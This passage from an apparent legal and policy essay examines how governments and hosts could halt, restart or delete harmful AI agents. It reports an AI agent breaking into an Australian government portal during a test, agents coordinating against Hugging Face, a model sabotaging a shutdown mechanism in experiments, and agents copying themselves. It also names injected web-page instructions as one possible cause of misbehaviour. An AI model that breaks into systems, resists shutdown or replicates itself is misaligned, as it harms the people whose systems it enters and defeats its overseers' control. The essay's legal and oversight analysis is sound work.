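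Mine-safety inspectors, who belong to the same department, can immediately order everyone out of a dangerous area. The difference probably has more to do with the history of mining disasters than with any principle.

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is supposed to sue if pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the EPA can issue an order itself, after consulting state and local authorities and trying to confirm its information. The order lasts at most 60 days unless the EPA sues within that time. In May 2021, the EPA used this power to stop the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had sprayed oil onto nearby homes. The refinery's owner, already in financial trouble, filed for bankruptcy in July. A temporary order can therefore have permanent effects, since a company that fails during a halt gains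 little from later winning in court.

Courts can sometimes act almost as quickly as officials. In November 1971, when smog settled over Birmingham, Alabama, a federal judge signed an order in the middle of the night requiring 23 companies to cut or stop production. He needed to know only that the air was dangerous and which factories were polluting it. A judge deciding overnight whether an AI agent's traffic was an attack would need more technical help.

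Aviation law gives officials the most freedom. After the second 737 MAX crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The FAA said on 12 March 2019 that it had no basis for an order, then grounded the aircraft the next day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. Its order took effect at once, had no expiry date and lasted 20 months. Airlines could still apply to fly the aircraft without passengers, for example to storage.

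The Clean Air Act is probably the best model for a single agent that is doing harm, because officials can act within hours but must soon justify the action to a judge. The workplace rule suits slower disputes, such as one over an agent that copies an airline's fares. An open-ended order makes sense mainly when every copy of a product shares a dangerous fault, as with the 737 MAX, and even then a court or independent panel should review it periodically.

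Free speech law may push American legislators in the same direction. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of restrictions on dangerous AI, argues that limiting access to a model through a programming interface would be an administrative prior restraint, in which officials block speech before it occurs. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case. If the same rule applied to models, the government would have to sue, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act leaves it to the company to sue. The argument is weaker for an order against one agent that is breaking into servers, because such an order targets conduct rather than speech.

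Outside review matters most when officials may have a bad motive, because they are unlikely to find their own actions unlawful. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* notes that a federal judge found the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

### Paying for mistaken halts

Under the rule in the Chicago case, an inspector who destroyed good poultry had to pay for it, even if the mistake was honest. American officials are now usually immune from personal liability for reasonable decisions, and the federal government has not agreed to pay damages for most discretionary decisions. A private party that obtains a preliminary injunction must normally post security, which can compensate the other side if the order proves wrongful, but the federal government is exempt.

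Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, an officer who finds an imminent risk to health can close a restaurant immediately, but the closure lapses unless the local authority applies to a court within three days. If the authority misses the deadline, or the court finds that the risk did not exist when the officer acted, the authority must compensate the owner for the loss. Because the authority pays rather than the officer, the officer has less reason to hesitate in an emergency.

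A similar rule for AI agents could be affordable if officials halt agents on decent evidence. Suppose one in ten of the agents they halt is dangerous and the costs are the same as before. For each dangerous agent they halt, they also halt nine harmless ones and owe $18 million in compensation, but they prevent a loss of $100 million. At the 2% threshold, compensation would use up everything the halts saved. A large compensation bill would be a warning that officials were acting on too little evidence.

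Private hosts need different treatment, because a host that had to pay for every mistaken halt would wait too long to act. If the law excuses hosts from liability for brief freezes based on recorded evidence, a levy on operators could instead compensate customers harmed by mistaken freezes. An operator that ignored an earlier warning or disguised its agent would have a weak claim to compensation.

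Compensation is a poor remedy for some of the losses a halt can cause. If a halt stops an agent that reminds a patient to take heart medicine, the patient needs another reminder that day. Whoever orders a halt should therefore arrange a substitute for essential services, or warn the people who rely on them, before considering compensation.

### Starting again

None of the forty AI instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may resume. Restarting Anthropic's models in stages after the June order was sensible, but nobody had announced the conditions in advance, so neither the company nor its customers could predict how long the outage would last.

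When the FAA lifted its order grounding the 737 MAX, it required airlines to install new flight-control software, change some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers before returning each aircraft to service. Pilots had to complete new training. Before lifting the order, the FAA's administrator, a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft himself. The agency had also stopped letting Boeing certify individual new aircraft of this type, which addressed the risk that the company would approve its own work too quickly.

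Engineers traced the crashes to a system that relied on one faulty sensor. Developers may never find such a clear cause for an AI agent's behaviour, and a rule that required one could keep a useful agent off indefinitely. If they find none, the conditions for restarting the agent should be based on its behaviour in tests and the limits on what it can do. An independent evaluator could recreate the situation that led to the halt, and the operator could remove the tool that made the harm possible.

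Restarting a halted agent also has practical hazards. If a host freezes the trading assistant on Friday and releases it on Monday, the assistant may carry out Friday's orders at Monday's prices. Its owner should clear the pending orders, replace any keys that a stranger might have copied, and limit it to reading the account for a day before it trades again.

The operator also needs a deadline for the decision, since an authority that is blamed only for restarting an agent too early has reason to delay. Under the Food Safety Act, an owner who has fixed the problem can ask the local authority to lift the closure. The authority must decide within 14 days and give reasons if it refuses. If the halt was a mistake, two weeks would be far too long for a business that uses the agent every hour, but officials might need only a day or two to check a specific repair.

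## Agents that act across borders

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by having an agent research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister gave to parliament on 23 November.

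OpenAI told Services Australia in an email that the agent had sent instructions through the server's public page and made the server carry them out without a password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed the server's files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of old test and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

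When Australia announced the breach, ministers said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But by 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that day that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email.

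### What Australia could have stopped

By September the agent's activity had ended. But suppose an analyst at Services Australia had noticed the agent while it was reading the files. Australia controlled the portal and the networks that led to it, but the agent's program and model were on OpenAI's machines, presumably in the United States.

International law separates a state's power to make rules from its enforcement jurisdiction, its power to carry out its orders in a given territory. The usual starting point is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. After the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and convicted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over him. In 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six, and its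 president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

The Court held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. Turkey could apply its criminal law to the collision, but it could arrest the officer only because he had come to Turkey. Lawyers now dispute how far states may apply their laws abroad, but they rarely dispute the limit on enforcement.

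Australian criminal law already covers hacking from abroad if the result occurs in Australia. But the main offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended such access, and an agent is not a person the police can charge. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

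In September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a review of the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* included whether existing offences and enforcement mechanisms were sufficient. The government has kept the findings secret, but on 10 November it published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, which is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, which would remove the need to prove intent. The government also plans a regulator that could fine companies for failing to report incidents rapidly, and intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

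Such laws would change what Australia may punish, but they would not let its police enter a data centre in Texas. The parliamentary hearing had a similar limit. Kwon answered questions because he had flown to Sydney. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), and an Australian committee cannot enforce a summons in California.

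### Asking the state where the agent runs

If the agent had still been active, Australia could have called OpenAI and then asked the US government to make the company act. The two countries cooperate closely on crime. Since 2024, an agreement between them has let Australian investigators seek data on serious crimes directly from American companies. Both also belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members keep contact points open 24 hours a day and can ask one another to preserve evidence. But these arrangements concern evidence, and neither obliges the United States to halt an agent. American officials would also need their own legal power to act, and the AI Kill Switch Act, if Congress passed it, would leave the decision to the US Secretary of Homeland Security.

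A state has some duty to stop harm that comes from its territory. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them because it kept a close watch on the channel. It said that a state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states.

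An Australian claim against the United States over the June incident would have failed because the word "knowingly" in the rule requires the US government to have known what the agent was doing. Nobody has reported that it did, and OpenAI itself had not noticed. A victim state that discovers an attack should therefore send its evidence to the other government as well as to the company, so that the government has the knowledge the rule requires.

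How far the duty applies to computer networks is disputed. A United Nations group of government experts, which included Americans, Russians and Chinese, listed it in 2021 among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is a guide to the international law of cyber operations by independent experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. It treats the duty as binding, but only where the harm to the other state is serious. Disabling a hospital network would qualify, but reading some file names on a statistics server would not.

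A request also works only if somebody answers it. Australia and the United States are allies, yet Australian officials' first scheduled call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was five days away, although they spoke to others at the company sooner. Rival countries have more reason to suspect that a request is a trick or that an accident was an attack.

At their summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such cases. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one establishes a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's abbreviation for super intelligence, while the Chinese one uses "AI" instead. A separate dialogue on risks and benefits was to meet in November according to the Chinese announcement, or by November according to the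 American one.

The channel is supposed to help calm serious incidents. But the White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Neither announcement mentions halting an agent. Before the summit, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and authorise the next step. If a Chinese official reported that an American agent was attacking a bank in Shanghai, the call would help only if the American who answered could reach somebody with power over the developer.

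People who think that only recognised public bodies may order a halt can easily accept this route, since a public authority makes the decision. However, that authority is not in the victim's country. If the Australian government considers an agent dangerous but the US government, which makes the decision, considers it a valuable test, the agent keeps running.

### Blocking the agent at home

Australia doesn't need foreign consent to act on equipment within its own borders. Services Australia could take the portal offline, as it did in September. The government could also have internet providers block the agent's traffic, and order an Australian data centre to suspend any part of the agent that ran there.

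Blocking an internet address can cut off unrelated sites. In 2013, Australia's financial regulator asked internet providers to block the address of a fraudulent investment website. More than a thousand other sites shared that address, including the Melbourne Free University's, and were blocked too. Agents also change addresses. In July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a stranger's cloud application. Services Australia would have done better to fix the flaw in its portal than to try to block the traffic.

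Of the routes, blocking poses the least difficulty for the claim about recognised bodies. If Australia bans an agent and New Zealand allows it, each decision takes effect in the country that made it, and neither government has to give way. But blocking protects only the country that does it. An agent shut out of Australia can still attack another country, and a small state with few security staff may not know what to block.

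### Ordering a company to act worldwide

A government can also use its power over a company's local business to control what the company does elsewhere. The leading example is *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a small technology firm in British Columbia, accused a distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from the results on google.ca, but Datalink moved its goods to new pages, and buyers could still use Google's other sites.

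The Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. Google did business in British Columbia, so the courts there had power over it, and the majority thought that a narrower order would not prevent the harm. The two dissenters objected that Google had done nothing wrong and that the order was effectively permanent. The majority replied that Google could ask the Canadian courts to change the order if it made Google break another country's law.

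Google instead went to a federal court in California, which ruled later that year that the order was unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with a statute protecting internet companies. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to lift the order. The judge refused in 2018 because the American court had not found that obeying the order would break American law. Both were recognised courts acting within their powers, and neither had to accept the other's view.

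The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). Under EU law, people can have some results about themselves removed from searches of their names. CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Google €100,000 for removing such results only from its European sites and, later, only from searches that appeared to come from the country concerned. The Court held that EU law requires a search engine to remove the results across the EU and to prevent or seriously discourage users there from getting around the removal, but does not require it to remove them worldwide. Other countries balance privacy against access to information differently. The Court added that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal, so a national authority could still order it in a suitable case.

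An Australian judge was similarly reluctant. In 2024, the country's online safety regulator told X to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid them from users in Australia, but the regulator wanted them hidden everywhere, because Australians could disguise their location. The Federal Court declined to extend a temporary worldwide order. The judge saw an obvious risk to relations between countries if Australia decided what people elsewhere could watch.

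These cases apply only partly to agents. Google can show different search results in different countries because it answers each search separately, but halting an agent that runs on a single server stops it worldwide. A constraint can be narrower. Australia could have required OpenAI to keep its agents away from Australian government systems during tests, which would have prevented the Medicare breach and let the research continue.

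Equustek obtained a worldwide order after a local one had failed. Regulators could likewise try a local constraint on an agent first, and go straight to a worldwide halt only if a local constraint would plainly be useless, for example against an agent that uses computers in many countries to attack a single country. They should also check that the company can apply a limited order. In June, Anthropic could not do this, and an order about foreign nationals resulted in every user being cut off.

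Worldwide orders are a problem for the view that recognised bodies should decide whether to halt an agent. If Australia orders a worldwide halt and the United States merely permits the agent to run, OpenAI can comply with both by halting it, so the most cautious government sets the rule for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse among states. If twenty regulators each have a 5% chance of mistakenly ordering a worldwide halt, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 64%.

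A sharper conflict arises if one government orders a company to stop its agent and another orders the company to keep it running, perhaps because the second government's armed forces depend on it. The company must then disobey one of them, probably the one that can hurt it less. In that case, a rule meant to keep the decision out of private hands would leave it with the company. A company may also leave a small country's market rather than obey its order.

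### Disabling a server in another country

Suppose an agent is shutting down Australian hospitals from a server in a country whose government does not respond to Australia. Australian law forbids the hospitals to hack back, but it gives the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, the function of disrupting cybercrime by people abroad. That statute determines whether the agency may act under Australian law, but states disagree about whether acting would violate the other country's sovereignty.

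*Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports a majority view that a remote operation violates another state's sovereignty if it causes physical damage there or disables equipment so that it needs repair. It records no agreement on lesser effects, such as slowing a computer down. Under the manual's stricter approach to policing, police who take over a botnet's control servers abroad to gather evidence, without the local state's consent, violate its sovereignty even if nothing breaks, because law enforcement there is reserved to that state's government. By that reasoning, an official who remotely ended an agent's program abroad to enforce Australian law would violate the other state's sovereignty, while a defensive operation with the same effect might not.

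Britain takes the most permissive position. In 2018, its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that international law contains no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention. That ban covers coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself, so shutting down a private agent on a rented server would probably not violate it. France's armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that any effect another state produces on French territory by digital means breaches French sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024, saying that a state acts unlawfully if it enters computer systems in another state without authorisation, however little harm it does.

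The Corfu Channel judgment counts against the British position. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the Albanian waters for mines without permission, partly to collect evidence before somebody removed it. The Court held Albania responsible for the deaths, but it also held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. Britain could reply that warships in a channel are a physical intrusion and a command sent over a network is not, though this reply is weaker when the command makes a machine stop.

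A state harmed by another state's unlawful act can sometimes respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act meant to make the other state comply with international law. But the conduct of a private company's agent is not ordinarily attributed to the country it runs in, so a state harmed by the agent may have to rely on necessity, an excuse for breaking international law that does not require the other state to be at fault.

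Article 25 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility (2001) sets the conditions under which a state may plead necessity to excuse breaching an obligation to another state. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and a state that contributed to the emergency cannot plead necessity. The Commission's best-known example is the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon, which ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters, and spilled oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

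Ending the attack on the hospitals could meet these conditions if attempts to block it had failed, nobody abroad had responded, and the server did nothing important for its own country. Guesses about what an agent might do next would not be enough. In 1997, the International Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, because the environmental dangers it feared were uncertain and not imminent. A plea based on the Medicare breach would have failed almost every condition, since Australia could switch off the portal. A state whose plea succeeds may still owe compensation, as the shipowner did after damaging the dock in a storm.

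A government that relies on necessity first decides for itself whether its action is justified, and the International Court of Justice can review that decision only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The principle that only recognised bodies may act does not settle which government may act here, because both are recognised and each may believe that the other is breaking the law.

**The Emotet takedown.** Consent removes most of these difficulties. Emotet was malicious software that infected well over a million computers, and its operators let other criminals use those computers for a fee. In January 2021, police from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine jointly seized or took over its control servers. The EU's police and judicial agencies, Europol and Eurojust, coordinated the operation. Each country could deal with the servers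 on its own territory. The US Justice Department specified that foreign officers, working with the FBI, had replaced the software on servers abroad.

Infected computers then fetched an update that German police had prepared. It cut their contact with the criminals and made Emotet remove itself on 25 April. The update reached computers in many countries that had not taken part, so even this cooperative operation proceeded partly without consent. In the Coreflood case, by contrast, the substitute server had sent its stop command only to computers in the United States. The European operation did more good, and owners of infected machines had little reason to object to losing Emotet, but the owner of an AI agent might have good reason to object to losing it.

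Police investigated the Emotet botnet for about two years before they took it down, and its operators rebuilt it within ten months. Governments that want to stop an agent within hours will need to agree beforehand on who may act on whose servers, and under what conditions.

### A body above governments

Locke defended public authority as a way to keep individuals from judging their own disputes, but he noticed that governments would still judge theirs. In section 14 of the *Second Treatise*, he writes that the rulers of independent states are in a state of nature with one another. A supporter of exclusive public authority therefore has a reason to want an international body that could decide when two governments disagree.

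Once the UN Security Council finds a threat to peace, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it require every member state to interrupt communications with a country, in whole or in part. The Council could presumably also require a state to halt an AI agent. But the United States and China each have a veto, and most of the leading developers are in one of those two countries.

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for the most capable AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The authority would inspect systems, require audits and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security", which would let it constrain systems and perhaps halt them. The IAEA has less power. It can inspect a nuclear site and report a violation, but it cannot close the site,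 and a serious case goes to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether each state regulates its AI developers properly. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states. The organisation would have no direct power over companies, so national regulators would still order the halts. This is easier for governments to accept, and it would push a careless state to create the regulatory powers that its neighbours need it to have. However, withdrawing a certificate would be too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking a target such as a hospital.

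## Copies of an agent, and agents on private machines

An order to stop "the agent" can be unclear even when the court clearly has the authority to issue it. Software is easy to copy, so the phrase could mean one running program, every program the same operator runs, the model file they all use, or modified versions of that file made by other people. Another copy may continue the harm if the order is narrow, but a broad order will halt agents that did nothing wrong.

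### One model file and a hundred agents

Suppose three operators run a hundred agents between them on the same open-weight model. A law firm uses seventy to sort documents. A shop uses twenty to answer customers' questions and has retrained its copy of the model on its own catalogue. A marketing agency uses ten to write to potential clients. One of the agency's agents finds a list of stolen passwords and starts logging in to strangers' mailboxes.

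How many agents to halt depends on the cause. If the agent read malicious instructions planted on a web page, the fault may lie only in that agent's memory. If the agency told all ten to get addresses by any means, the other nine may soon do the same. If the model tends to use any password it finds, all hundred agents are suspect, though the shop's retraining may have removed the fault.

On the first evening, investigators put these three possibilities at 70%, 25% and 5%, and guess that retraining leaves a fault in the model half the time. With these invented figures, the choices are:

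| What the order covers | Agents halted | Not yet harmful | Chance that the cause survives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| All the agency's processes | 10 | 9 | 5% |
| Every agent on the original model file | 80 | 79 | 2.5% |
| Modified versions as well | 100 | 99 | 0% |

Extending the order from one process to ten removes 25 percentage points of risk and halts nine more agents. Extending it from ten to a hundred removes only five more points and halts ninety more agents. The first extension therefore reduces risk fifty times as much per agent halted. It is sensible to start with the agency's ten unless a repetition would be catastrophic. The investigators can narrow or widen the order once they have read the logs.

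If the agency's ten agents share one loaded copy of the model, ending the model's process stops all ten. An order to stop only one agent should therefore identify the program that acts on the model's outputs for that agent, and the credentials that program holds.

### Who counts as the same agent

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and the logs contain the name of a copy that nobody can identify.

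The three authors distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give each unit a reason to behave. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner can't foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes.

Thick identity matters for a halt because copies may work together. Arbel and colleagues compare them to twins. If one twin does wrong and doesn't care what happens to her sister, punishing the sister achieves nothing, but if both are content as long as either succeeds, the law has to deal with both. OpenAI's agents in July were closer to the second pair, since some 700 of the 1,200 worked together against Hugging Face. Halting one process would have achieved almost nothing. Halting all 1,200 would also have stopped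 about 500 that had not joined, but with little harm, since they were all part of a test.

Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of copies they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the researchers' instruction mentioned shutting down "the machine" rather than the model. Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. That may be right, but the resistance changed with a few words of the prompt, so it is weak evidence of a stable goal.

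One proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. A public register would name the owners. The A-corp could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. An AI with the A-corp's master key could issue limited tokens to other agents, allowing one to read some settings, for example, and another to spend up to $100. It could withdraw any token without affecting the others. Banks and other firms would check an agent's token before dealing with it.

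If the marketing agency ran its agents through an A-corp, a court could have one agent's token withdrawn or freeze the whole A-corp. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that the law can confiscate an A-corp's assets, so the court could also take its computing power. The law firm's and the shop's agents would keep running. A court order would therefore have a definite target, but mainly at the level of the operator, and a fault in the model file would affect all three businesses.

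The tokens are probably the part of the proposal most useful for stopping agents, and they don't require a new kind of company. The rest of the theory works slowly, perhaps over years, and assumes that agents weigh losses sensibly. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge of an A-corp to guard its resources, and expect those that trust the wrong subordinates to run out of money.

Registration is another difficulty, because an agent without a token could not open a bank account but could still attack a badly secured server. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and suggest making A-corps a condition of access to American markets and computing power. They would also limit an owner's liability to the value of the stake, which could tempt a criminal to set up an A-corp with almost no capital. They reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable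 for a company with too little capital. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, whom they oppose, would ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have already had to decide which copies an order covers. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum over face-recognition models the company had trained on users' pictures. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its app. The order identifies models by the data used to develop them, so a model retrained from one of Everalbum's would presumably count too. A similar order in the example above would cover the shop's retrained version as well as the original file.

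Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material it was legally required to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but it had to list what it kept and swear another statement once that duty ended. The FTC could interview staff, demand records within ten days and pose as a customer. The agency also promised to publish the company's compliance report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

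Rite Aid's case involved copies held by outside parties. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) required the pharmacy chain to delete its customers' images and everything derived from them within 45 days. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify every outside party, other than government bodies, that had received such material, tell them to delete it and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward the replies to the FTC. The order doesn't generally bind those outside parties, so if one of them ignored the demand, the FTC would probably have to bring a new case.

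These orders were meant to take away what companies should not have had. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. He noted that earlier offenders had kept their algorithms. A deadline of 45 or 90 days suits that purpose, but a dangerous agent must be halted the same day.

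The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, works faster and defines copies more narrowly. It covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the consent of the person shown. The victim can request removal without going to court. Since May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

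A site that distributes model files could follow a similar rule by computing a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each file and comparing it with the banned file's hash. But changing a single number in the model produces a different hash, so somebody could defeat the check in seconds. A rule that also covered files derived from the banned one would apply to the altered file, but an investigator would have to show where that file came from.

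The 48-hour rule also encourages mistaken removals, because a platform risks a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The Act sets out no procedure for the person who posted the image to object. With a model file, the person who posted it might be a competitor's customer who depends on it for work.

### Proving that a copy has gone

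A sworn statement is reliable only if the person who signs it is well informed and honest. In 2015 Facebook learned that an academic had passed data on its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook demanded that both delete the data, and both certified that they had. In March 2018 Facebook announced it had received reports that some of the data still existed.

Inspecting one computer gives no evidence about whether copies of a model exist on others. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an inexpensive portable drive. An employee could keep a copy in a drawer, and the company's managers might swear in good faith that none existed.

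*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), by Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik, describes a way to prove that a device's old contents have been erased. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for a result that the device can compute only if it still holds all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so a correct answer means there was no room left for the old contents. The method was designed for small devices, and it can't show whether a copy is stored elsewhere, such as on a separate drive.

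So a deletion order works mainly through fear of punishment. This makes it useful against a company, where managers, auditors or former employees may report a violation, but much less useful against a person who runs an agent alone.

Once a developer has released a model's weights to the public, it can't withdraw them, even if it wants to obey an order to do so. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week, somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them, and programmers were soon building modified versions.

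California legislators tried to allow for this in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", a provision Perez also notes. The bill treated unmodified and lightly retrained copies as derivatives of the original, but a full shutdown covered only copies the developer controlled. That limit was fair to developers, who can't switch off a stranger's computer, but it meant the duty would have ended at publication, when the copies became hardest to stop.

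Removing a dangerous model from the main download sites still does some good, because fewer people will find it and some will not trust an unofficial copy. But the most important decision comes before release, when a public authority that wants to limit the use of an open model has to act on test results alone.

**Copies that agents make.** In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that agents built on two open models had set up working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), reported success rates of 5% for models from 2023 and 60% for models from 2025 in its self-replication tests. These tests were simplified, and the institute had earlier found that models were weak at passing identity checks and at keeping a copy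 running for long. But models have improved a great deal since, so the figures probably understate what they can do now.

An agent whose model runs on a developer's servers can usually copy only its own program, and every copy still depends on the developer for the model. An agent that runs on open weights can copy the model too. An order against such an agent should name any copies it has made as well as the original. Some of those copies may be on computers whose owners don't know they are there.

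### The agent in the spare room

The owner of the trading assistant has moved it to a home computer and an open model, and a stranger now complains that it has been trying passwords on her brokerage account. If anyone tries to stop it, the owner can argue that the computer is his property, that its contents are private, and that the state may not search his home without good reason.

Property is the weakest of these. Owning a computer doesn't include a right to use it against other people's accounts, and the state may sometimes destroy property to protect a neighbour even when the owner has done nothing wrong. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered an owner to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmless to them but deadly to nearby apple orchards. The US Supreme Court upheld the order, although the owner received only $100 towards the felling and nothing for the trees' lost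 value. Halting a program for a few days is a small imposition by comparison.

Privacy is a stronger claim, because an investigator who reads the logs of an assistant that handles somebody's email and money sees a detailed record of that person's life. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems. The state may secretly access them remotely only when there are concrete signs of danger to something as important as life, liberty or the foundations of the state, and normally only with a judge's approval. An agent attacking a hospital would probably meet that test, but the trading assistant would not.

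The rule against unreasonable searches matters most when the police don't yet know which home to search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a heat sensor at a house in Oregon from the street, because the lamps used to grow marijuana give off heat. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and presumptively required a warrant. Computers that run large models also give off heat, so the police could not scan a street for them this way without a warrant.

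They seldom need to. The stranger's broker can hand over its records of the attempted logins, which show an internet address. With the right legal process, the internet provider can identify the customer who was using it. If the address belongs to the owner, and not to somebody whose computer an attacker has taken over, a judge then has evidence about one particular house. In an emergency, American police may enter without a warrant to prevent serious injury, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), where officers had seen a fight through a window.

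The owner therefore has little basis for objecting to an order to stop one agent that is harming someone, but a strong basis for objecting to a search of many homes to find out who is running which agents. A law that required everyone to register a home agent, or to install software that let officials inspect it, would affect many thousands of harmless owners for each dangerous one.

### Exemptions for personal use

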